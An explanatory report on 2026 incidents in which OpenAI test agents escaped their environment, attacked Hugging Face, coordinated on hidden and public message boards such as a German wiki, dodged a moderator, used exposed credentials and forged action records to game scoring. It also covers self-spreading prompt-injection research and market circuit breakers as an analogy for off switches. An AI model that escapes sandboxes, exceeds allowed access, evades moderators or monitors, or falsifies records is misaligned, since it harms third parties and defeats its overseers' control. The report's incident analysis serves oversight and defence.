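OpenAI's report mentions no alarm at Organization 1, Modal or Modal's customer. All three were in the middle of the cascade and had useful off switches, but no obvious reason to use them. Modal's technology chief told Fortune (2026) that the customer had made an entry point public without requiring a login, and that Modal's platform was never breached. A login requirement would have kept the agents out of their main base, but it might not have stopped the attack, because the agents also relayed requests through public web services that needed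 no account.

JFrog could fix Artifactory but had no remote control over OpenAI's installation. ToolsLib (2026) reports JFrog's statement that it released fixes for all customers and that the copies it hosts were already protected. Customers who run Artifactory themselves, as OpenAI did, had to install the update. The flaw that OpenAI reported on July 6 was also different from the one the agents used two days later, so the agents could still have got out even if the reported flaw had been fixed instantly.

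Hugging Face could protect itself without anyone's cooperation, but after it shut the agents out, they were still running at OpenAI and could look for another target.

### Twelve hundred agents and one message board

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research examined the agents' behavior for OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board. Those that did posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

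The attack spread from agent to agent through the board. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board. METR counted 533 active agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them soon joined in. OpenAI unknowingly added more participants by launching further batches on July 10 and 11, and new agents that found the board during the attack joined very quickly. Holding back new runs on July 10 would have made the attack smaller, even without any action against the agents already running.

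Stopping the most active agent would probably have done less than cutting off Artifactory. That agent handed out about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and many of its recipients passed work on to others. But by July 11 its share had fallen to about 5%, as other coordinators took over. Artifactory, the shared service, was the hub in the branching model's terms, and it was much harder to replace. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the agents' unauthorized communication through Artifactory went through the single storage area that METR studied, and METR found only a small amount elsewhere.

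The agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another. In one case the group waited because an agent had asked for time to prepare a data transfer, but in another, agents ignored requests to pause. One agent stopped because it judged an action against Hugging Face to be unauthorized, then resumed when a different agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part at all. A stop message from a human might have worked on some of these agents, but there is little reason to think it would have worked on all.

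#### Why they kept going

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers, but they believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

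In Anthropic's replays, a model that had a way to give up used it every time, which suggests that a similar option would have helped here. Most agents that submitted an answer would also have ended their runs, but these kept working because they thought a correct answer was not enough.

#### How far the numbers can be trusted

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main board. They estimate that this material covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity there, so the totals are unlikely to be far off, but they cover only July 7 to 13 in detail. The agreed scope excluded the earlier message boards, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response.

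The finer details are less certain. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes caught only much later. METR didn't notice them lying, but it is not confident it would have. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records of actions, which the agents under investigation had planted while testing ways to fool the scoring system. Those METR found were small and obvious, but better forgeries would have been harder to find.

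METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

The attack had already shrunk before Hugging Face stopped it. A large share of the agents' runs stopped at about the same time early on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day.

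### What a working contact would have saved

The long delays came before OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact, when neither company knew that it had anything to tell the other. Hugging Face's disclosure listed an email address for security reports, and OpenAI got in touch one day after the disclosure. On July 20, the companies took less than a day to work out that they were investigating the same incident.

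An emergency contact would have saved no time from June 27 to July 10, because Hugging Face had nothing to report then. The problem was inside OpenAI, which had the relevant alert and the power to stop the test.

On July 10, a contact at Hugging Face could have helped only if someone at OpenAI had been reading the board, and nobody was. The agents posted the 14 Hugging Face credentials almost 19 hours before they uploaded the first malicious dataset, so someone reading the board could have asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials in time. Stopping the test would have protected Hugging Face from these agents without a phone call, but the credentials were in a public dataset, so anyone else could also have found them.

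Between July 13 and July 20, Hugging Face knew about the attack but didn't know whom to contact. Reaching the right people at OpenAI on the first day could have saved up to a week. This would mainly have helped OpenAI, because the agents had already lost their access to Hugging Face. OpenAI could have stopped its tests before July 19, when the agents read the company's stored secrets and took over part of its cloud systems.

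Three days is a more realistic estimate. The companies were already in contact on July 17, and OpenAI might have recognized its own Artifactory from a list of the addresses and accounts seen in the attack. This depends on when Hugging Face found the Artifactory's address in its logs, which OpenAI's report does not specify. An emergency contact scheme would be more useful if it required the victim to share such a list with anyone who asks, including a company that believes it is only a customer.

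Arranging trusted access to commercial AI models in advance could also have sped up Hugging Face's investigation. The company first tried to analyze the attack with these models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program for trusted security users only after the attack. Hugging Face still finished in hours work it would normally have expected to take days, so the filters probably delayed it less than the missing attribution did.

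#### A rule for deciding faster

On June 27 and July 19, the delay came from people deciding how to respond to an alert. OpenAI's monitors now page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on automatic shutdowns for when nobody answers.

If the July 19 alert had counted as severe, this rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. It would probably also have required a pause on June 27, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. Whether the rule works will depend on which alerts OpenAI classes as severe and who has to approve a restart.

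OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This would have saved the most time and required no contact with anyone. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behavior after studying the incident.

### How common such incidents are

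More incidents became known as companies looked harder. In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face attack, and for a few more during other tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta, like Anthropic, reported models hacking real systems during tests. In September, after Nolan (2026) and others had reported on OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) reports that these were the first under a new disclosure framework.

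Ten days later, on September 26, Axios published *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating a much larger number of incidents, in the tens of thousands. These included escapes from test environments, improvised message boards and attempts to avoid monitoring. Most were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

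That figure counts steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, including failed attempts and some tests in which the companies were trying to provoke bad behavior. It does not estimate how many cascades reached another organization. By comparison, Anthropic had found four serious incidents in reviews of its own transcripts.

Even a low rate of escape attempts can produce a large total. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it could not complete the task any other way. At that rate, a million such runs would include 15,000 attempts. The rate in ordinary use should be far lower, but sources at the companies told Mills that the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so responders cannot investigate every alert as thoroughly as OpenAI eventually investigated this one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,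 has called the Hugging Face attack the most severe incident the company has seen, but on June 27 it appeared only as an alert about a network scan.

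## Agents that act on one another's public posts

The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated on a message board inside OpenAI's network, and OpenAI could have taken the board offline at any time. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI agents had set up a similar board on a German hobby wiki. A volunteer moderator was the only person deleting their messages, and by September the wiki's host still hadn't heard from OpenAI.

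Agents can trigger one another without direct contact. One agent writes on a public page, and another finds the page, acts on it, and may then post its own results for a third. The post remains after its author has stopped running, so shutting down the author does not stop other agents from acting on it. A post also has no fixed list of recipients, so neither the author's operator nor the site's owner can tell how many systems will respond.

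Agents follow some posts because they are useful, such as those that answer a question the agents are also working on. Other posts contain prompt injections unrelated to the reader's task. An agent that reliably ignores instructions in web pages is protected against these injections, but it will still use a correct answer. Most of the activity on the German wiki involved useful posts, so better resistance to prompt injection would have done little to stop it.

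### Eighteen thousand posts on a forgotten wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on DseWiki, a 25-year-old wiki for programmers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade.

The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, and as little as 65 seconds for a later question. An answer that another agent had already found was therefore very useful. OpenAI allowed the agents to read the web but not to post on it. But DseWiki's old software accepted edits through requests that looked like ordinary page visits, and OpenAI's controls let those requests through.

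The agents made their first edits to DseWiki on May 24, mostly lists of useful links. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that a moderator cleaned these up as spam on June 2. On June 16 the agents began to address one another directly. Over the next week they made about 13,000 edits, or nearly 80 an hour. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions.

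On June 19, a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. An agent noticed the pattern and responded by creating a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ, so that the moderator would reach it last. It also told the other agents where to find the page.

The next day, an agent posted a trick for getting around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another agent wrote that the trick had worked. This is the clearest example of a post on the wiki leading to an action elsewhere, but the only evidence of the action is the second agent's claim. Von Arx and her colleagues could read what the agents wrote on the wiki, but not their reasoning or OpenAI's records of what they did.

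#### Who stopped it

Internet addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on June 21. The agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a brief return on July 1 and 2. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI intervened. The timing fits, but the tasks could also have ended on their own, and OpenAI's statement did not specify when the company learned of the incident.

On June 26, the wiki received visits from 33 addresses linked to OpenAI. The next day, the company's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue. If the visitors were employees looking into the wiki, some people at OpenAI already knew that its agents had built one unauthorized message board when the on-call staff decided not to act on another. It is unknown whether anyone had told the on-call staff about the wiki.

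### What the site's owners could do

DseWiki's moderator could delete pages by hand, but this was slow, and the agents were watching. Turning off editing would have worked much better because it would have stopped all posting at once, and a wiki that gets two edits a year would have lost almost nothing. Wikipedia could not do the same without shutting out its own editors.

Finding someone to contact was harder. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher," and that public server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The moderator could have complained to either company. But anyone can put "OpenAI" in a username, and a volunteer clearing out spam had little reason to suspect that an AI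 company's test was behind it.

OpenAI was in a better position to make contact. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis. He told Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, that OpenAI had not contacted him as of September 9, more than eleven weeks after the first visit from an address linked to the company. By then, DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

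Even an operator that wants to warn people may struggle to reach them. The two reporters could not reach DseWiki's operator, and the owners of several other obscure sites did not return their messages. Leitner replied, so whoever hosts an abandoned site may be a better contact than its owner.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI first said it could not respond to a report it had not seen, and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. On September 5, the day after the report came out, it confirmed that its agents had written to several internet sites. In the same statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* includes in full, OpenAI argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behavior. On September 16 the company published a voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

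Reporting may have been mandatory in the European Union. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. Nolan writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki but would not say when. If the wiki counts as a serious incident and OpenAI knew of it on June 21, the 15-day deadline passed on July 6. But the report went to regulators, and two months after that date Leitner had still not heard from OpenAI.

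### More sites, found from outside

Von Arx and her colleagues found the wiki in late August by asking Kimi K3, a model from a Chinese company, what kinds of websites agents might be able to write to. Its suggestions included old wikis, and when they asked for examples, the software family that DseWiki uses was near the top of its list.

This may help explain how so many agents ended up on the same obscure site. If one company's model can produce the software's name without looking it up, another's probably can too, and agents that search for it independently could arrive at the same place. Willison suggests that the model may instead have learned which wiki to use during OpenAI's training. In that case, deleting every page would not have been enough, because new agents would already have had the address. OpenAI has not said which explanation is correct.

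Others soon found more sites. Within hours of the report, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and phrases the agents used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that an online group he belongs to had traced likely activity to at least 14 sites, though most finds were small and many were unconfirmed. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 more sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Reuters could not verify each claim, but every investigator its reporters spoke to had found more than ten sites.

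The table draws on Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) and Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026), which covers an investigation by the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia.

| Site | What the agents left there | What other agents did with it |
|---|---|---|
| A wiki that a high school chemistry teacher had built | Almost 30 edits between May and July, with links to help with tasks | Unclear |
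| Simple text-sharing sites | More than 100 messages about a task on Iowa cancer statistics | Worked on the task together |
| Vanderbilt University's public statistics page | Database queries and one person's access key, in a log of page visits | Unclear |
| Etherpad, a note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts | Notes about their tasks | Apparently nothing |

At Vanderbilt, the agents visited the address of one campus news item tens of thousands of times with their text added to the request, and the university's statistics page displayed the text. They wrote no posts, so a moderator looking for suspicious ones would have found nothing to delete.

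The access key was for a website on which the FBI publishes crime statistics. The developer Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had searched the web for keys that people had accidentally exposed, including one on a GitHub page. The agents then used these keys to get data from the FBI's site. They were acting against a third party, although the data were public and the keys only got them past limits on automated use. Revoking the keys would have been an effective way to stop this, because a revoked key doesn't work no matter how many pages still display it.

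Agents also tried to use Wikipedia's citation tool and Etherpad to fetch data from other websites. The attempts on Etherpad failed, and Wikimedia found no evidence that agents had coordinated on its sites or stolen information from it. But it found that OpenAI's agents had made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May. Although Wikimedia has a security team, it started looking only after the news reports, and it was concerned about how much effort the search took.

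Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that the security company Asymmetric Security studied activity from March to September 20 and found that OpenAI's agents took data, most of it public, from the websites of 55 organizations. These findings concern what agents did to websites, and most of them are not evidence that one agent's post set off another agent.

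### Moltbook

Unlike DseWiki, Moltbook was designed for AI agents. It is a social network that opened in January 2026, and only agents are supposed to post on it. Many of them run on OpenClaw, the program that the unauthorized Cline release installed. Moltbook's setup instructions told each agent to return every few hours, download a file from the site and follow it. Moltbook's operator, or anyone who broke into the site, could change what a huge number of agents did by editing that file.

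At the end of January, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to the internet. Outsiders could read the agents' login credentials and rewrite existing posts, so an attacker could easily have turned a popular post into a prompt injection. Wiz told the operator, who closed the gaps one after another within hours. The news site 404 Media, which also reported the flaw, wrote that Moltbook went offline for a time and reset every agent's credentials.

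A reset like that, which DseWiki's moderator had no way to do, stops every agent from posting until its owner logs it in again. But the agents keep running, because they are on their owners' computers or rented servers. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million registered agents, an average of roughly 88 each. To stop all the agents, Moltbook would have had to persuade thousands of people to shut theirs down.

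Norway's Simula Research Laboratory examined posts from a 72-hour period and found 506 with hidden prompt injections, about 2.6% of the total. The count does not show how many agents obeyed the injected instructions or passed them on.

It is also hard to tell whether an agent or its owner decided to post something on Moltbook. Gizmodo describes many of the posts as bots performing at their owners' request. When two agents appear to be triggering each other's posts, a person may therefore have directed each step. This makes Moltbook weaker evidence of automatic spread than the German wiki, where agents answered one another within minutes.

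### Instructions that copy themselves

Experiments have shown that a prompt injection can spread by itself. In March 2024, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi) demonstrated this with AI email assistants. Later that year, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari) extended the idea to teams of agents and gave this kind of attack its most common name.

In Lee and Tiwari's attack, an outside document contains instructions for the first agent to ignore its task, do something harmful and copy the whole set of instructions into its output. The next agent reads that output and does the same. The agents can also divide the harmful work, with one collecting private data and another, which can run code, sending it out. In a simulated town where agents met in random pairs, the number of infected agents grew slowly at first, then quickly, and leveled off as fewer uninfected agents remained.

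Lee and Tiwari propose labeling every message that comes from another agent, so that the agent reading it does not mistake it for an instruction from its user. Labeling worked much better in combination with other safeguards than alone. Cohen and colleagues tested a filter that compares what an agent reads with what it writes, since a self-spreading instruction has to reproduce itself. In their tests, the filter caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. A site such as Moltbook could run a similar check on new posts without access to anyone's agent.

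In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested a single step of such a chain. One agent in a team read a malicious web page, and the researchers recorded whether the team then ran the attacker's code. Teams using OpenAI's GPT-4o ran it in 58 to 90% of trials, depending on the software that coordinated the agents. The attack could succeed even when each agent, tested alone, refused to do anything harmful. The handover tests by Wu and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that 2026 models have a similar weakness, since those agents were far more willing to continue unsafe work than to begin it.

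Neither experiment measured how far an instruction would spread on a public site, where the number of readers matters at least as much as each reader's chance of obeying. Suppose 1,000 agents read a post, and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it and posting a copy that another 1,000 agents read. The branching ratio R is then 2, and the instruction spreads even though 99.8% of readers ignore it. If the site shows each new post to only 400 agents before checking it, R falls to 0.8 and the spread dies out. GPT-4o's failure rates were hundreds of times higher than 0.2%, though newer models are probably harder to fool.

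### How far a site owner's off switch reaches

A site owner can lock a page, ban an account or take the whole site offline. These measures take effect on that site immediately, but they don't stop the agents from running. When Wikipedia's editors banned an AI agent earlier in 2026, they also tried to block it with a kill switch and to find out who ran it. Gizmodo reports that the agent then complained about the ban in posts elsewhere, and that its owner, Jacobs, admitted he "might have suggested" this.

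OpenAI's agents spread out without an owner suggesting it. They were using more than ten sites within the same few months, and on DseWiki they prepared backup pages while the moderator was still deleting. If the moderator had locked the wiki on June 16, the agents would have lost their busiest board and needed some time to gather on another. The delay could have mattered a great deal to agents with 65 seconds to answer a question, but the lock probably would not have ended their coordination.

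The operator can do more, because it controls both the agents and their training. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the agents communicated because their training rewarded it. If he is right, OpenAI could make public message boards much less attractive to the agents by changing how it scores these tasks, including boards that nobody has found yet.

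That depends on the agents still running on the operator's machines. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technology, describes how an agent could rent or break into computers elsewhere, where its operator could no longer turn it off. The agents on the German wiki are not known to have done this. Moltbook's operator already faces a version of this problem, because the agents on the site run on thousands of people's machines.

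Wikimedia has asked AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify, so that owners can choose how the agents may use their sites. If agents carried a label naming their company, a site could block all of that company's agents in advance, without having to recognize each account. Agents might drop the label to stay hidden, and some of those on the wiki shared advice on masking their activity. But OpenAI seems to have routed its agents' web traffic through its own server, which could add the label to every request. An agent could then visit a site unlabeled only if it found a way around the server.

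## Market circuit breakers: trading halts since the 2010 flash crash

DseWiki's moderator could have locked the wiki, but the agents were already using other sites. US stock exchanges have had an answer to a similar problem since 1988. If share prices fall far enough in a day, every exchange in the country stops trading at once, no matter who is selling or why. The rule behind this is a market circuit breaker, which halts trading automatically when prices move past a set threshold. (Programmers later borrowed the name for code that stops calling a failing service.)

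Trading programs at competing firms have been triggering one another for much longer than AI agents have, so there is already evidence of how well trading halts work. The results are mixed, and the most successful halt on record lasted five seconds.

### May 6, 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures markets. They reconstructed the day of the flash crash in a joint report in September 2010, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

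Prices had been falling all day when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began passing them to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the mutual fund company's algorithm sold faster because its rule was to sell 9% of that volume. Under this rule, the algorithm sells 900 contracts if the market trades 10,000 in a minute. If the same contracts then change hands twice as often, it sells 1,800, even though nobody new wants to own them. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13,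 high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The mutual fund company finished selling in about 20 minutes, though it had once taken over five hours to sell the same number of contracts.

At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stopped falling and then recovered. The pause worked by interrupting the feedback loop long enough for buyers to place orders. It didn't stop the original seller, whose algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising.

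The pause covered only futures. CME Group, which owns the exchange, testified that stocks had moved almost in step with the E-mini until the pause and then kept falling steeply. CME had an interest in praising its own software, but the regulators' timeline also shows futures starting to recover before stocks.

The fall spread from futures to stocks through firms that profit from price gaps between markets, which bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Many other firms' programs paused automatically because prices had moved abruptly, and staff checked whether the data were right. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm that made it, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some shares sold for a penny and a few for $100,000, because the only quotes left were placeholders that nobody had expected to trade at. By 3:00 p.m. most stocks were back near their earlier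 prices.

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Someone who had bought a stock at half its 2:40 price kept it, but someone who had paid a third did not. The exchanges chose the 60% threshold after the crash, so a firm willing to buy during it could not know whether its purchases would stand, which gave it one more reason to wait.

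The crash did not require any program to malfunction. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-mini's trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded the same way as on the three days before. This is compatible with the regulators' account. Programs that had been harmless all week made the effects of an unusually large sale much worse without changing how they traded.

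### Thresholds that went out of date

The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger on May 6 because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the market fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because under the rules of the time a fall of that size no longer triggered a halt after 2:30 p.m.

Regulators reset the thresholds twice before the flash crash, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), the order that made the current rule permanent. The first version, adopted after the crash of October 1987, halted trading when the Dow fell by 250 points and again at 400, which were then falls of 12% and 19%. Share prices rose, and by 1996 the same point falls were only 4.5% and 7%. The SEC approved higher thresholds, but they were still too low on October 27, 1997, when a fall of about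 4.5% triggered the first halt. Trading resumed half an hour later, and prices fell until they hit the second threshold. The industry thought that neither fall had justified a halt. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998 (10, 20 and 30%) and lowered them after the flash crash.

Today, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13% and for the rest of the day at 20%. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m., because the market closes at 4:00.

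A separate rule is meant to prevent large, sudden price moves in single stocks, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the SEC's guide for investors. Exchanges refuse any trade outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, the original bands were 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others, and twice as wide around the opening and close. If a stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Because the band moves with the price, the rule stops a stock from falling 20% in a second but not over an afternoon.

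### Knight Capital had no limit of its own

All of these rules respond to prices, but a firm can ruin itself without moving prices much. On August 1, 2012, a software fault at the brokerage Knight Capital sent about 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while the firm was trying to fill 212 customer orders. The SEC found that Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million.

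By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others it did not own, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. The purchases and sales nearly balanced, so they had little effect on the S&P 500 and would not have triggered a market-wide halt however long the fault had lasted.

Other firms and the exchanges could see that Knight was trading heavily, but not that it was doing so by mistake. Only Knight could see that it had sent 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The SEC therefore requires brokers to set their own limits. Its market access rule, adopted six months after the flash crash, requires controls that block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, as City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* explains.

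Knight had a tool that monitored its risk, but Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, notes that the tool had no link to the system that entered orders, so passing a threshold did not stop orders. An internal system also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Knight's staff kept looking for the fault while the orders went out. According to the SEC's order, one attempted repair made things worse. Knight had installed new software correctly on seven of its eight servers, and engineers removed it from those seven, which reactivated the same faulty old code there. A kill switch, a single command that cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones, would have let them stop first and investigate afterward. OpenAI similarly tells its own responders to pause unless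 they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. At Knight's rate of loss, a 30-minute delay would have cost about $300 million.

### Over 1,200 pauses in one morning

On August 24, 2015, the single-stock rule halted trading so often that it added to the disruption. Most of the trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a set of stocks and whose share prices should match the value of those stocks. That morning, safeguards against a sell-off kept many stocks on the New York Stock Exchange from opening on time. Traders could no longer tell what the funds' holdings were worth, and the funds' prices dropped sharply.

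InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading pauses that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of just over three each. The other 80% of such products had none. The S&P 500 fell by less than 6%, so the market-wide rule didn't apply.

Each pause worked as intended for a single security. But traders used the prices of the funds and their stocks to value each other, so halting some while the rest kept trading cut off information when traders most needed it. The late openings can't fully explain the price swings, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly even though all its stocks had opened on time. Still, the morning gives reason to be careful with partial halts. An AI agent that keeps placing orders after losing one of its data sources is in much the same position as those traders.

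### China's four-day rule

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016, after a turbulent year. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the main index fell 5% and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%.

China's market-wide circuit breaker triggered both of its trading halts on January 4, 2016, the first trading day of the year, and again on January 7, when the session ended less than half an hour after it began. Regulators then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

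China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States. After the first halt ended, anyone who still wanted to sell that day had to do it before prices fell another two points, and knew that everyone else was in the same position. The first threshold was also tight for a market as volatile as China's. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the economist Hui Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argues that a more volatile market needs a wider band, because fairly ordinary news triggers a halt when the band is tight.

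### The four US halts of March 2020

The current US rule was first used at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The times and closing figures below come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges, the brokers' self-regulator and advisers from large trading and investment firms. Falls are measured from the previous close.

| Date (2020) | Start of the halt (Eastern Time) | S&P 500 at its lowest that day | S&P 500 at the close |
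|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts worked very well at stopping trades. The S&P 500's value is recalculated every second, and a shared data service compares it with the thresholds and alerts every exchange when it crosses one. Each stock's home exchange then halts trading in it, and the other exchanges cannot resume until the home exchange does. Trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped on time on all four days, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

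Some trades still got through. Options exchanges halted about 900,000 types of contract, but roughly 5,000 options trades were made after the four halts had begun, and the exchanges cancelled them. CME did not receive the stock exchanges' data feed. Its staff halted futures by hand when they heard the announcement on a conference call, about a minute after each threshold was crossed. Around 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime, and CME did not cancel those trades.

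The call was one of the better parts of the design. Each time, the New York Stock Exchange opened it before the index had fallen 7%, emailed everyone on a prepared list of contacts at other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses, and kept the line open until everything was trading again.

Rehearsals had also helped. While preparing for a test in 2019, three decades after the circuit breaker was introduced, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening the day after a 20% fall. They settled on a common procedure in March 2020, when they might have needed it. After the four halts, CME agreed to reopen stock-index futures five minutes before stocks, so traders would have a price to go by.

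#### Did the halts calm anyone?

The Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market, since prices became less volatile afterward. The SEC reviewed the same study and called the evidence inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, so there was almost no trading beforehand to compare with what followed. Volatility also normally declines over the morning even without a halt, and some stocks became more volatile after trading resumed. The SEC did accept that the halts had caused no apparent harm.

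The index fell further after every halt, but that isn't evidence that the halts failed. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, the exchanges that first agreed on circuit breakers did not expect them to change the direction of prices. The halts were supposed to keep a panic from pushing prices too far. It is very hard to tell whether they did so in 2020, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without them. Chen saw no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as the index approached the threshold, and thinks trading would probably have been fine without the halts.

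### The magnet effect

An expected halt can also make a price fall worse. Traders may rush to sell before trading stops, which pushes the price toward the threshold and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains why this could happen even if nobody panics. It compares models of the same market with and without a circuit breaker, in which investors trade to share risk and adjust their holdings whenever news arrives. A halt prevents these adjustments. Suppose an investor has $100, borrows another $100 and holds $200 of stock. If the price falls 10% while the market is open, the investor can sell on the way down and limit the loss. If trading stops and reopens 10% lower, the investor loses $20, a fifth of the original money, before being able to sell.

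Investors therefore want to own less stock when a halt begins. Others will buy it only at a lower price, so the price falls closer to the threshold and the wish to sell gets stronger. In the model, volatility and trading rise steeply near the threshold, and further large falls become more likely than large rises. The circuit breaker also generally lowers stock prices, because buyers take into account the risk of being locked in.

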